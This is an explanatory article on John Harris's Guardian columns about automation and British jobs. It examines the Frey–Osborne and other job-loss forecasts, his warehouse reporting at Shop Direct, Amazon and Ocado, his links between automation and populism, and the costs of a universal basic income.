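# John Harris's Guardian columns on automation and the future of jobs in Britain

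## Who John Harris is, and the forecasts his columns rely on

John Harris is a British journalist who has written since at least 2016, mostly in the Guardian, about automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people were paid to do. He argues that former mining and manufacturing towns now depend on shops, warehouses and other routine work, that machines threaten this work as well, and that politicians have hardly started to think about the threat.

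Harris has worked for the Guardian since 2005. He tends to write about "the gap between politics and everyday life", according to the European Press Prize's *John Harris*. His publisher's page, John Murray Press' *John Harris*, lists a weekly column, the Politics Weekly UK podcast and an Orwell Prize for political journalism. He and John Domokos created Anywhere but Westminster, a Guardian video series that has run for more than ten years. They visit towns and talk to residents, aiming to root political journalism in "the experiences of people and places too often ignored", according to the Orwell Foundation's *John Harris and John Domokos*.

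Harris comes to automation as a reporter. His columns combine his own interviews with people in towns and estimates of the number of jobs at stake, which come from economists, consultancies and a trade body. A reader has to judge those estimates separately from his reporting.

His main pieces on the subject, in order:

- **6 September 2016.** "Does the left have a future?", a long Guardian essay. The blog post From Arse to Elbow's *Common People* (2016) answered it the next day.
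- **September 2016.** An essay for a collection on the future of the left, in which Harris (2016) wrote of "the decline of old-style work".
- **21 July 2017.** A New Statesman article on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work: Harris (2017), in *Free money for everyone*, asked whether it would ever happen.
- **25 November 2017.** "Meet your new cobot", a Guardian feature. A cobot, or collaborative robot, is a machine built to work next to people.
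- **January 2018.** "What happens when the jobs dry up in the new world?", in the Guardian.
- **April 2018.** "Ten million British jobs could be gone in 15 years", in the Guardian, which also ran it as "Ten million jobs could be gone in 15 years. What then?"
- **Later.** A Guardian column on *The Technology Trap* (2019), a history of automation by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. The free-market Adam Smith Institute replied to it in *John Harris' little misunderstanding*.

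### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In 2013 Frey and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*, and much of the British debate stems from it. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The Oxford Martin School (2017), where Frey works, gives the period as the next two decades, but the paper was vaguer. Naked Capitalism's *Technology Displacing Jobs* quotes its wording as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

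Their method had five steps.

1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that scores each occupation on the skills and abilities it needs.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 of these occupations and gave each a label by hand: 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, 0 if not. They chose occupations they felt confident about.
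3. They named three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work that machines still did badly: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. Nine O*NET scores stood in for these, among them originality, persuasion, caring for others and finger dexterity.
4. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. This is an algorithm that learns which patterns in the nine scores go with a 1 and which with a 0. They then ran it on all 702, and each occupation came out with a probability between 0 and 1.
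5. They called any occupation above 0.7 "high risk", added up the people working in those occupations and divided by total employment.

If $p_i$ is the probability for occupation $i$ and $E_i$ the number of people in it, the last step is

$$\text{share at high risk}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0.7}E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

and for the United States this gave 0.47.

The classifier's score, $p_i$, estimated how likely an occupation was to belong with the ones that the researchers had labelled 1. Cashiers scored 0.97, but this does not mean there is a 97% chance that cashiers will vanish. The calculation left out wages, the price of the machines, customers' tastes and any record of how fast employers had taken up earlier machines. It was based on 70 judgements that a roomful of specialists made about technology as they saw it in 2013. Those judgements may have been good, but they were not observations, and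 neither are the scores calculated from them.

### The British figures

The usual figure for Britain is 35%, which Frey and Osborne of Oxford produced with the consultancy Deloitte in 2014, a year after their American paper. The RSA, a London charity that publishes research on work, credits it only to Oxford's "landmark study", while Prospect's *Robotisation* credits only Deloitte. The British figure is lower than the American one because Britain has a different mix of occupations.

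The Bank of England's figure of 15 million jobs is larger, partly because the Bank did the last step of the calculation differently. Andy Haldane, then its chief economist, gave the figure in a 2015 speech. In a passage reproduced by Slashdot, a technology news site, he said he had multiplied the probabilities of automation by the numbers employed. The total is therefore $\sum_i p_i E_i$, with no cut-off at 0.7. An occupation with 100,000 workers and a probability of 0.4 would add 40,000 jobs to Haldane's total but none to Frey and Osborne's. Haldane called the result a "broad brush estimate".

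The think tank IPPR later restated Haldane's figure, in *The policy challenges of automation*, as 15 million jobs facing "a medium to high risk". That wording suggests a count of particular jobs above some level of risk, but Haldane did not calculate his figure that way.

Two organisations had published the ten million figure in Harris's April 2018 headline. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, estimated in March 2017 that about 10 million British jobs could be automated by the early 2030s. Of these, 2.25 million were in retail, according to *2.25m retail jobs at risk of being replaced by robots by 2030* (2017), published by the trade news site Retail Gazette. IPPR's own analysis also put the number at more than 10 million, a third of all jobs, but over two decades.

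The 15 years in the headline point to PwC. So does the Guardian's own coverage. Brown, Lloyd and Souto Otero (2018), in *The prospects for skills and employment in an age of digital disruption*, collected headlines and claims of this sort from the British press, and one of them is the Guardian's line of 24 March 2017 that more than 10 million workers were at high risk of losing their jobs to robots within 15 years. PwC is therefore the likelier source, though the match of number and period is the only evidence for it. (IPPR has a third figure in circulation as well: openDemocracy's *Automation can set us free* cites it for 13.7 million jobs "under threat", or 44%.)

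The last forecast, that a third of retail jobs would go by 2025, comes from the British Retail Consortium, the trade body for retailers. In 2016 it estimated that the sector could have up to 900,000 fewer jobs by 2025. Lancaster University researchers put the retail workforce at roughly 2.8 million, so a loss of 900,000 would be just under a third.

The consortium forecast actual employment by a set date, so anyone can check the result. According to the Morning Star's *900,000 jobs put at risk by digital shop revolution*, it blamed both the growth of online shopping and a higher minimum wage. The article adds that Britain already had about 40,000 fewer shops than ten years before. The consortium speaks for the companies that would have to pay the higher wage, so its claim about the wage calls for some caution. When a shop closes because its customers have gone online, its workers' jobs have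 not been automated in quite the sense that Frey and Osborne had in mind.

### Occupations, tasks and a shop worker

Frey and Osborne gave every cashier the same score. Other economists thought this was the main flaw in the method, because people with the same job title can do very different work and most jobs include something a machine does badly.

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid Frey and Osborne's estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work, such as selling, advising, or working in a group. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, then calculated a new probability for each worker instead of each occupation. They kept 70% as the threshold for high risk, and put 9% of American jobs above it, compared with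 Frey and Osborne's 47%. The British share was about 10%.

Retail jobs show why the estimate fell so far. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 0.92 probability of automation, yet only about 4% of the salespeople in the survey did their jobs with hardly any group work or face-to-face contact.

Counting tasks can also produce a high estimate. PwC used the same kind of survey data with a different statistical procedure and estimated about 30% for Britain. According to Imperial College London, a report for the House of Lords gave a range of 10% to 50% of jobs in Britain and other advanced economies, while the Royal Society and the British Academy gave 10% to 30%. The choice of method accounts for much of the difference between estimates, which can be fivefold for a single country.

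Suppose a supermarket has 20 shop workers, each on a 40-hour week. Each spends 16 hours at the till, 4 hours counting stock and changing prices, and 20 hours helping customers, sorting out returns and dealing with problems. If machines could do only the tills, the counting and the prices, half of each worker's week could be automated, but none of the 20 jobs could be automated completely. McKinsey's *Automation in retail* similarly estimates that about half of all retail activities could be automated, while only about 5% of jobs across the economy could be automated completely.

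How many of the 20 jobs are at risk?

| Way of counting | Jobs at risk, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| By occupation: a score of 0.92 is above the 0.7 line, so everyone counts | 20 |
| By multiplying, as Haldane did: 0.92 × 20 | 18.4 |
| By task, simplified: a job counts only if machines could do over 70% of its hours | 0 |

The staff and the machines are the same in every row, and none of the three answers is a good guide to what the manager will do. At supermarket checkouts, one employee can look after four to six self-service tills, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's report *Retail revolution to provide better but fewer jobs*. The 20 workers spend 320 hours a week at the tills. If the new tills are as quick as the old ones, the shop needs only 53 to 80 of those hours, saving the equivalent of between six and seven full-time jobs. The manager might cut those jobs, or move people to the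 shop floor and cut none.

Even if a task-based forecast finds few jobs that can be fully automated, employers can still cut staff by automating parts of several jobs and sharing the remaining work among fewer people.

### What "at risk" means

In all of this literature except the retail consortium's forecast, a job at high risk of automation is one that researchers judge machines could technically do within some period, which doesn't mean that machines will do it. IPPR says in the same passage as its ten million figure that the pace and extent of automation will depend on economic and social factors as well as technical ones, starting with relative costs. Employers mostly won't buy a machine that costs more than the person whose job it can do.

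The totals also count only the jobs that could go, not those that may appear, although PwC, for one, expected new technology to create some. Morgan, of Leeds Beckett University, cites a Deloitte report which found that British employment rose by 3 million between 2001 and 2016, even though it fell in 160 of 366 occupations. Deloitte took the shrinking occupations as a sign that machines would eventually displace people. Someone else could take heart from the overall rise, and it is not clear from the figures alone who is right.

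The headline "Ten million British jobs could be gone in 15 years" exaggerates. "Could" is fair, but "gone" turns a judgement about what machines might be able to do into a possible fall in employment, which PwC did not forecast. Newspaper columnists seldom write their own headlines, and the mistake was common. In January 2016 the Daily Telegraph ran "Robots are coming for your job", another of the headlines that Brown and colleagues collected.

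The forecasts also differed by industry and by place, which perhaps mattered more to a writer with Harris's interests than the national total. In a 2017 report with the bank Citi, the Oxford Martin School estimated that 80% of jobs in retail transport, warehousing and logistics were at risk. PwC found that jobs in education, health and social work were the safest. According to openDemocracy, the research group Centre for Cities estimated that nearly 30% of jobs in Sunderland, Stoke and Mansfield could be automated within 12 years, compared with 13% in Oxford and Cambridge. These percentages have the same weaknesses as the national ones. The ranking is a little more reliable, because it depends only on the assumption that routine work is easier to automate than teaching or nursing. The heaviest predicted losses were in towns that had already lost one set of industries.

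## Harris's case: automation threatens the work that replaced industry

Harris writes about places that lost their main source of work when the mines and factories closed, and that could now lose the jobs in shops and warehouses that replaced it. He makes this argument across several pieces, and some of its steps have much better evidence than others.

Harris put the first step most bluntly in his January 2018 Guardian column, *What happens when the jobs dry up in the new world?* He described retail work as "all many places currently have left" and cited a warning from the Oxford Martin School that it "is likely to vanish, as it has done in manufacturing, mining and agriculture". Manufacturing employs far fewer people in Britain than it did but still exists, so "vanish" presumably means a steep fall.

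Harris doesn't back this step with employment figures for particular towns. "Replaced" is also a loose word here, because a town's new jobs may not go to the people, or even the families, who had the old ones. Most of the warehouse pickers at Ocado, an online supermarket he visited in 2017, were women, while the miners and steelworkers of an earlier generation were mostly men.

### The Shop Direct closures

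His most concrete example is Shop Direct, a company he guessed plenty of readers wouldn't know. It grew out of two catalogue businesses, Littlewoods and Great Universal Stores, and by 2018 it was selling online through Very and Littlewoods.com. Its staff packed orders and dealt with returns at three sites in the old cotton-mill country of Greater Manchester: Chadderton and Shaw, near Oldham, and Little Hulton, south of Bolton.

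In April 2018 the company proposed to move all of this work to one "fully automated" 500,000-square-foot centre in the east Midlands. Harris wrote in *Ten million British jobs could be gone in 15 years* that the move would cut 1,177 full-time posts and 815 agency roles, while the new site would have jobs for only about 500 people. He called the proposal "probably the starkest example I have yet seen of this era of automation".

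Together the three sites had 1,992 jobs, so the new centre would need about a quarter as many people. The country would lose roughly 1,500 jobs, but Greater Manchester would lose nearer 2,000, because the remaining jobs would be in another region, too far away for most warehouse workers to commute. The move would have taken those jobs from Greater Manchester even without automation.

Automation may not account for all of the 1,500 job losses either. According to Retail Systems' *2,000 jobs axed in Shop Direct automation plans*, Shop Direct had spent 18 months reviewing its warehouses. It complained of poor access, awkward layouts, loading restrictions and a lack of space, and wanted a central site with room to grow. Merging three warehouses into one usually cuts some jobs whatever the equipment, since one building needs fewer managers and security guards than three.

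Still, this is a better example of automation than the high-street shops that closed because their customers had gone online. Shop Direct was an online retailer, and FashionNetwork (2018) reported that its sales had risen almost 6% in a year, to more than £1.9 billion. The company expected to handle more orders with far fewer people. It had decided that the machines were worth their price, a calculation the forecasts leave out.

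The figures come from a plan at the start of a consultation. Building was due to begin in May 2018, and the company meant to start leaving the Manchester sites in mid-2020 and have the new centre fully running by the busy season of 2021. Derek Harding, its interim chief executive, said the proposals were necessary for growth. Mike Aylward of the shopworkers' union Usdaw said he did not regard the closures as settled, and Retail Systems reported that he was about to meet local MPs and Oldham Council to seek a way to make the company reconsider.

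### What Harris saw at Amazon, Ocado and Aviva

Five months before the Shop Direct column, Harris visited automated workplaces. His Guardian report, *Meet your new cobot* (2017), starts at an Amazon warehouse for online orders on the outskirts of Manchester.

In some Amazon warehouses, people walk the aisles to find goods, reportedly covering up to 11 miles in a shift. In Manchester, pickers stay at closed workstations. Robots bring the shelves to them, and a screen shows each picker what to take next. Each robot locks on to a fabric tower of shelves with a corkscrew motion, lifts it and follows barcodes on the floor. People still check quality, assemble boxes and pack them. Amazon was also trying to automate packing, through a yearly competition for robots that can identify, grasp and box an object. A team from Brisbane had just won with a machine that used suction cups and a two-fingered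 claw.

At Ocado's centre in Hatfield, conveyor belts carried crates to pickers, who earned between £8 and £10.65 an hour. Harris watched a Romanian woman called Ophelia, on a shift from 4.45am to 2.45pm, move spices, biscuits and toothpaste from one crate to another as the orders flashed up. She told him the job was "better than before", with "less walking". Automation had improved her job, but it might also eventually replace her.

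Ocado had a newer system at Andover in Hampshire, where robots lifted products from the top of a floor-to-ceiling stack and took them to the pickers. Ocado didn't let journalists in, so Harris relied on what its staff told him and on a film shot from a drone. An order of 50 items took around two hours at Hatfield and around 15 minutes at Andover.

The figures measure how long an order takes, not how much work people do on it, so they don't show that Andover needs an eighth of the workers. Suppose a picker at either site needs four seconds for each item. An order of fifty items would then take 200 seconds of human work at both sites, and the crates would spend the rest of Hatfield's two hours travelling or waiting. Andover may well need fewer people per order, but the two times can't show how many fewer.

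The same goes for Amazon, whose robots had reportedly cut the time for an order from more than an hour to 15 minutes. Harris has one relevant figure, an estimate that preparing an Amazon package involves no more than a minute of human work. He doesn't say who made the estimate or how long the work took before Amazon used robots, so it's hard to draw a conclusion from it.

Roy Perticucci, who ran Amazon's European warehouses and deliveries, admitted to Harris that "there are probably fewer people involved than there were before" in getting a book or a record to a customer. But he argued that automation creates more opportunities than it destroys, and thought the last hundred years of industry had proved it. Amazon's senior staff also pointed out that the company employed more than 500,000 people, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That increase doesn't refute Harris's argument, because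 a company that takes customers from other shops can hire thousands of people while the total amount of work in retail falls.

Analysts at the bank Credit Suisse had studied Ocado's patents and concluded that half its staff could be gone within ten years. Alex Voica, who handled public relations for Ocado's technology division, replied that people and robots work better together, and that some customers value the driver who comes to the door. Ocado had tested driverless delivery vans in Greenwich that same year. Matt Soane, the division's general manager, said the change was gradual and that "new possibilities open up" for people. Harris wanted to know what those possibilities were and who would get them.

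The third company, the insurer Aviva, fits the story of towns and warehouses less well. At its "digital garage" in east London, staff were building software to do the work of people who fill in forms and process claims. Aviva was using as many as 40 computer applications for this work. Its long-term aim was a system that already held enough information about customers to insure them without asking any questions. Andrew Brem, its chief digital officer, reckoned the company was "2% done". PwC had estimated that 32% of British jobs in finance and insurance might soon be automated.

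A newspaper had reported that Aviva planned to ask all 16,000 of its employees whether their jobs could be automated, and to retrain those who said yes. Brem remembered hearing about the scheme but said he had never found out "what was said to whom". Retraining is the usual promise in discussions of automation, but when Harris later asked Aviva about the plan, the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

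The Aviva example extends Harris's case beyond manual work. People can't watch claims software the way they can watch a robot carrying shelves, so a town could lose its office jobs with much less fuss than people in Oldham made about its warehouses.

### Who loses, and what they lose

PwC put the risk of automation at up to 46% for British workers whose highest qualifications were GCSEs (the exams pupils take at 16) or lower, compared with about 12% for those with a degree. Harris concluded that automation was "tangled up with inequality" and could soon widen the gaps between different kinds of worker. Like PwC's national total, these figures estimate only what machines could do.

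Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist behind the 47% estimate for America, told Harris much the same about who would lose. But he did not expect mass unemployment. He said there would always be jobs "if people are prepared to work for sufficiently low wages". Highly skilled people would gain. A 55-year-old who lost a job to a robot might find work that depends on dealing with other people, such as being a carer, beautician or fitness trainer, but it might well pay badly and wouldn't suit everyone.

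This prediction differs from the one in the headline about ten million jobs. Harris also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks automation may create a "useless class" of people with no economic value. Harris asks what new work there will be for millions of service workers. Unemployment should rise a great deal if Harari is right, but if Frey is right it may hardly change, and wages and job security will suffer instead.

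Harris's reporting fits Frey's prediction better than Harari's, and by April 2018 he seemed to be moving toward Frey's view. In the Shop Direct column he complained that "apparently low unemployment figures" kept people from seeing how fragile and insecure much work had become. That's a fair point, but it makes his case harder to disprove, because a good employment figure can't refute a prediction of low pay and insecurity. Anyone who makes that prediction needs to say what level of wages or security would show it was wrong.

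Harris thought both main parties were looking backwards. In a January 2018 Guardian column, he mocked Conservatives who longed for a "sepia-tinted England". He thought Labour still believed that "a dependable job in a factory" was the way to set people free. His April column went further, and at least some of the left agreed with him. A letter in the Guardian (2018) the following month began by saying Harris was right that the left had no comprehensive answer to automation.

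### From lost work to populist votes

In a July 2019 column, Harris linked automation to the rise of Donald Trump, Boris Johnson and Nigel Farage. He based it on Frey's *The Technology Trap*, and Resilience republished the column as *Why You Don't Hear Trump or Farage Talking About the Tech Revolution* (2019).

In the book, Frey argues that machines that replace workers make societies richer in the long run but often have "devastating consequences" for many people within their own working lives, in the words of Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Technology Trap*. The standard example is the weavers of early industrial England, whose skills lost value when mechanised mills arrived. The electricity and cars that later generations enjoyed did little to help them.

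Perticucci had used the same history to reassure Harris, saying that when threshing machines came in, the threshers "ended up doing other things" and lived longer too. He and Frey could disagree about whether to worry while agreeing on nearly every fact, because Perticucci was thinking of the eventual outcome and Frey of the people who died before it came. Frey told Harris that the short run "can last for a very long time".

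The book's title refers to Frey's argument that for much of history, rulers blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest, and this held back economic growth. Workers who can't protect themselves in the labour market may still turn to politics, and Frey thinks this is happening again. He points to American districts that specialised in heavily automated industries, which voted overwhelmingly for Trump.

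Harris takes from him the idea of the "disciplined self", the pride that men in particular learned to take in monotonous factory work because it supported a family. They lose that pride when the work disappears. Harris adds that white Americans had long treated hard work as their own virtue, partly by keeping black workers out of trade unions. Trump could therefore offer a scapegoat to people who feared for their jobs. Harris's example is Trump's claim that the black congresswoman Ilhan Omar despised hardworking Americans.

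Districts with many factory robots differ from other districts in many ways, and competition from China could also explain their votes. Frey and his colleagues tried to address this in a separate study of the 2016 election. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, they found relatively little overlap between the places most exposed to robots and those most exposed to Chinese imports or offshoring, so they could examine the effect of robots separately. That makes the American link more believable, but it doesn't settle whether automation is the main cause. *The Technology Trap*, a critical review of the book in *The National Interest*, is subtitled "More Than Automation Is Driving Inequality".

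Harris has much less evidence for Britain. He concedes that British factories had automated more slowly than those of many other countries and that unemployment was low. In place of voting data, he describes the empty shops that people walk past every day and the road that runs through Ocado's site in Hatfield. On one side he had seen software engineers in casual clothes, holding coffees, and on the other, pickers doing jobs that he understood the company would eventually automate. He thinks people know that even modest prosperity now depends on being on the right side of that road, and that this is "a key reason" why British politics had become so nostalgic and angry. He may be right, but he doesn't show that people who feared automation voted differently from people who didn't.

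The column's headline suggests an explanation for the populists' silence about technology, but Harris gives only part of one. He says they prefer to talk about globalisation, trade and bodies such as the EU. He also says a serious answer to automation would mean housebuilding, big changes to education and some kind of guaranteed income or social rights, none of which he hears from Trump, Johnson or Farage. Another likely reason, which he doesn't state, is that populists can campaign more easily against a foreign country or an institution in Brussels than against warehouse robots owned by a company that delivers their voters' shopping.

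The Adam Smith Institute replied that trade and automation are the same thing. America can send corn to Japan and get cars back, so trade works like a machine that turns corn into cars. Harris partly agrees, since he says in the same column that computers allow companies to manage factories on the other side of the world. But if the two are so alike, it is even more striking that politicians win votes by attacking trade and ignoring automation.

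Harris expected this to change. Following Frey, he thought populists would sooner or later propose slowing automation to protect their supporters, which he opposed. He wrote that the industrial revolution had eventually led to inventions that created jobs and freed people from drudgery, and that holding back the new machines would put similar gains at risk. Although he warns about automation in these columns, he has never opposed the technology itself.

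### From warehouse workers to first jobs

By late November 2025 Harris was writing about AI and a different group of people, the young and out of work. *With a million young people locked out of work* starts from an official estimate that 946,000 people aged 16 to 24 were not in education, employment or training (known in Britain as "Neets"). Towards the end, Harris adds AI as one more thing that makes it harder for them to get a first job.

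Harris takes his examples of employers from business news. New York magazine had quoted the founder of a data-sharing company who no longer hired junior programmers and saw "no reason to deal with young employees". Shopify, which runs software for online shops, had told its managers that they had to explain why AI couldn't do a job before hiring a person for it. Harris's own reporting for this column was a conversation with Roman Dibden, who runs Rise Up, a Manchester employment charity. Dibden described young people who had applied for 150 or 200 jobs without success, and some who had been interviewed by an AI bot.

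In 2017, the people at risk were warehouse pickers and shop workers with few qualifications, and a degree seemed to offer some protection. The danger has since moved to junior programmers, who are often graduates. People also lose out in a different way. Shop Direct's plan to close a warehouse involves a list of posts that a union can fight for, but when a company quietly stops recruiting beginners, nobody loses an existing job and there may be no announcement for a columnist to write about.

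Harris also gives AI a smaller role than he gave the robots. In the copy of the column published by The Podium Media, he blames the Covid lockdowns, underfunded colleges and a benefits system that threatens people more than it helps them. About 170,000 jobs had gone from company payrolls since the previous summer, and Guardian analysis suggested that nearly half of those losses fell on people under 25. Harris links these losses to the Labour government's decision to raise employers' national insurance, a tax on wages, which he calls "an epic mistake". He doesn't estimate how many British jobs AI had taken, and his two anecdotes from North American business wouldn't support an estimate.

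Harris repeats his political warning, but now about young people instead of former factory workers. He asks who will be surprised if their withdrawal one day turns into "uncontrollable fury".

In a July 2026 column, Harris returned to the older half of his argument, the death of major industry. According to a summary on the media database journalist.net, he wrote that the decline had left emotional as well as economic scars, and that past governments never had a proper strategy for recovery. He found, in the summary's words, "a rare sense of possibility" in Andy Burnham's plan to rebuild manufacturing, but warned that struggling towns would need to see real results. In 2018 he had teased Labour for dreaming about factory jobs, but he now seemed readier to take the idea seriously, provided it was funded.

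In August he wrote about AI's effect on the places that house it, rather than on jobs. Slough, west of London, has Britain's densest cluster of datacentres, which hold the computers that run AI systems. Harris asked whether the country would have to choose between datacentres and homes, since both need land, water and electricity. In November he returned to young people without work. Main Street Independent's *John Harris says respect and pay, not Neets, drive UK jobs crisis* (2026) reports his argument that the crisis will last until paid work again offers respect and decent pay.

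## What Harris thinks politics should do, and the replies

Harris thinks the left is badly placed to respond to automation, because it built its politics around "the worker" and still treats full employment as the goal. He made this argument at length in his September 2016 Guardian essay "Does the left have a future?" He wrote that left-wing parties across the West faced three problems at once. Traditional work was giving way to temporary jobs and self-employment, and might soon give way to machines. The right was leading a new revolt against globalisation. And politics was fragmenting so fast that no single party could expect to represent a majority.

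He also thought the left was better at demanding change than at understanding it. In that summer's Labour leadership contest, Jeremy Corbyn put full employment first among his ten pledges, and his challenger, Owen Smith, promised a new ministry of labour. Harris thought both men were planning for a world of secure jobs that was already disappearing.

Many voters Harris met no longer saw Labour as the party of work. A woman in Plymouth told a Labour canvasser, "I'm a grafter – you ain't doing nothing for me." A man in Redcar, a steel town in the north-east, said he would never vote Labour "because I work". These conversations support Harris's diagnosis but suggest a problem with his remedies, since people who take such pride in working may not warm to a party that wants them to work less.

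Labour's leaders soon moved some way towards him. In 2017 Corbyn told the party conference that automation could bring a "new settlement between work and leisure", which Pitts, Lombardozzi and Warner (2017) noted with some alarm in *Speenhamland, automation and the basic income*. In January 2018 Harris acknowledged that Labour had the "first stirrings" of a convincing programme, though he still thought the party was too fond of factory jobs. Kagan-Kans (2026) makes a similar complaint about the left's response to AI in *The left is missing out on AI*, arguing that the left has mostly chosen to hate, mock or ignore the technology.

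### From a three-day weekend to taxes on land

In 2016 Harris wanted the left to speak to people "as citizens, carers, friends and parents", roles he thought modern capitalism left little room for. He suggested a shorter working week, using the three-day weekend to illustrate the idea. He also wanted parents to get longer leave, and to be able to take it again when their children were older. He called for a revival of adult education, often for its own sake and not just to retrain people. He suggested that politicians might also help neighbours set up support networks to do some of what extended families once did.

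Harris offered these ideas as things the left "should be thinking about" and did not estimate their cost, so they fall well short of a programme. They also don't depend on automation, since a parent with no free time in 2016 could have wanted all of them even if warehouse robots didn't exist.

A shorter week would lower the pay of hourly workers unless their rate rose. Someone on £8 an hour, the bottom of the range Harris found at Ocado, earns £320 for five eight-hour days and £256 for four. Keeping weekly pay at £320 would mean raising the hourly rate by a quarter, to £10. Either the employer pays for the increase, or the worker produces more in each hour, or the government makes up the difference.

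Harris was interested in universal basic income before he wrote about automation. BIEN (2014), a network that promotes the idea, reported that he had suggested it for the centre-left in a Guardian column in April 2014. In the 2016 essay he said it was early days. He returned to it in 2017 and 2019, but has never committed to an amount.

His January 2018 column was firmer and more conventional. He wrote that only a powerful central state could deal with Britain's worst inequalities. He wanted it to start taxing concentrations of wealth, especially land and property, and to ensure that investment was "forcibly pushed" into neglected places. He also wanted it to redraw the line between public services and private business, which he thought more urgent after the collapse of Carillion, a big outsourcing company.

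That last proposal addresses the problem of towns more directly than anything in the 2016 list, but it leaves open the hard choice of what to fund. A government could spend the money on a bus network, a college or a grant to a company that wants to build a warehouse, and each would do something different for the people who had lost their jobs.

The 2016 essay also included a constitutional proposal that Harris saw gaining support. Labour would give up hope of governing alone, build alliances, and embrace proportional representation, under which parties win seats roughly in line with their votes. This might help the left win power, but it leaves open what a coalition should do about automation.

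### What a basic income would cost

The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, estimates in *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025) that paying every working-age adult about £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, more than the whole NHS budget. That monthly payment is the basic rate of Universal Credit, the main benefit. At £4,800 a year each, £200 billion would pay for about 42 million people.

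In *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, Widerquist and Arndt (2023) estimate that a much larger payment, of £8,040 to each adult and £4,020 to each child, would cost only £45 billion a year. They argue that the gross figure of £472 billion is misleading because most people would pay back some or all of the money in tax.

They assume that people who gain from the scheme pay income tax at 50% on everything they earn. Leaving aside the tax people pay already, an adult who earns $y$ pounds gains

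$$8{,}040-0.5y$$

Someone earning £10,000 would receive £8,040, pay £5,000 in tax and come out £3,040 ahead. Someone earning about £16,080 would pay as much in tax as they received, yet the gross cost still includes their £8,040. Subtracting the money that people in effect pay themselves reduces the cost to £139 billion. Replacing some existing benefits and allowing for the present tax system reduces it further, to £45 billion, or about 2% of national income.

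The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The IFS agrees that the government would take back much of the money from the people it paid, but worries that the higher taxes would undo the improvement in work incentives, one of the idea's main attractions. Widerquist and Arndt don't model that effect, and they leave open who would pay the £45 billion.

A basic income looks affordable on their figures, and they estimate that it would cut relative poverty from 17.9% of people to 5%. But a chancellor would have to defend a 50% tax rate on modest wages, when the basic rate is 20%. Over a small range of income, a few people who also receive housing benefit would lose more than 85p of each extra pound they earned.

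### What it would do for a town

Harris doesn't explain how a payment to individuals would revive a place that had lost its main employer. If all 1,992 jobs affected by the Shop Direct closures had been full-time at Ocado's £8 an hour, they would have paid about £33 million a year. The IFS's £4,800 would give the same people £9.6 million, less than a third as much, and this understates the gap because it compares a 2025 benefit with a 2017 wage.

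Everyone else in the town would receive the payment too. A poor town would probably gain overall, because richer places would pay more of the tax. Some of the extra money would keep local shops and cafés open and some would go to online retailers with automated warehouses elsewhere, but it wouldn't necessarily bring an employer to the town.

Pitts and his co-authors think it could make things worse. In 1795 magistrates meeting at an inn in Speenhamland, Berkshire, agreed to support poor labourers from local taxes, according to what they needed for bread. Employers could then pay less and leave the parish to make up the wage. Handloom weavers who might otherwise have left the trade went on competing with power looms for decades, in misery. Pitts and his co-authors also cite the historian George Boyer's finding that this relief discouraged labourers from moving to cities with better wages,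 and point out that the areas that relied on it most were among the worst off.

One weakness of the comparison is that parish relief rose as wages fell, which encouraged employers to cut pay, while a basic income stays the same whatever the employer does and makes it easier to refuse a bad job. Parishes with the most poverty also had the most reason to pay relief, so their poverty doesn't prove that relief caused it. Boyer's point about moving is harder to dismiss, because a payment barely large enough to live on might keep people in a town with no work.

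### What British governments have done with the idea

Labour came closest to adopting a basic income in May 2019, when the shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, suggested pilot schemes if the party won the next election (Malik, *The Return of Universalism to Social Policy*, 2019), which it lost. In July 2025, under a Labour government, a minister told an MP that the welfare department was not considering a basic income (Parallel Parliament, *Basic Income*, 2025).

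AI has slightly revived the debate about a basic income. Early in 2026 the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that the government was weighing a basic income for workers in industries that AI threatened, Fortune (2026) reported. Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* described the idea as "discussed, not adopted". Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, had supported it in the past, according to Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026).

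Policy since then has differed from what Harris proposed. In August 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing about jobs lost to AI. The September reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), listed a research institute, apprenticeships and an ambition to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Harris thought adult education should go beyond this kind of retraining.

In November the government backed a review of the benefits system by the former Labour minister Alan Milburn. Milburn proposes a means-tested Youth Allowance that young people would get in return for accepting obligations. Lee (2026) objects in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income* that a means-tested payment still shrinks as recipients become better off. The IFS would answer that someone has to pay for letting them keep the full amount.

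### The Guardian letters

Colin Hines of the Green New Deal Group, which campaigns for public investment in green work, backed Harris's complaint about the left in a May 2018 letter. He wanted to expand work that machines do badly, such as health, education and care for the elderly. Hines (2018) also wanted to make all 30 million of the UK's buildings highly energy-efficient, build affordable homes and restore local public transport.

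This plan would do more for individual towns than a basic income would, because every town has draughty houses to fix and old people to care for, and companies can't move that work to a logistics park in the east Midlands. There would also be plenty of it, since finishing 30 million buildings in 20 years would mean 1.5 million a year. Hines named ways to pay for the plan but didn't put a sum on any of them. They included fairer taxes, local authority bonds, green savings accounts and "people's quantitative easing", in which the central bank creates money for public investment.

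Harris could object that this is another call for full employment, with jobs in insulation instead of steel. But his own call for investment in neglected places supports a similar approach, and Hines at least told the government what to buy. The plan is weaker on care work, which Frey had told Harris was one of the badly paid jobs redundant workers might end up in. The government would also have to raise carers' pay.

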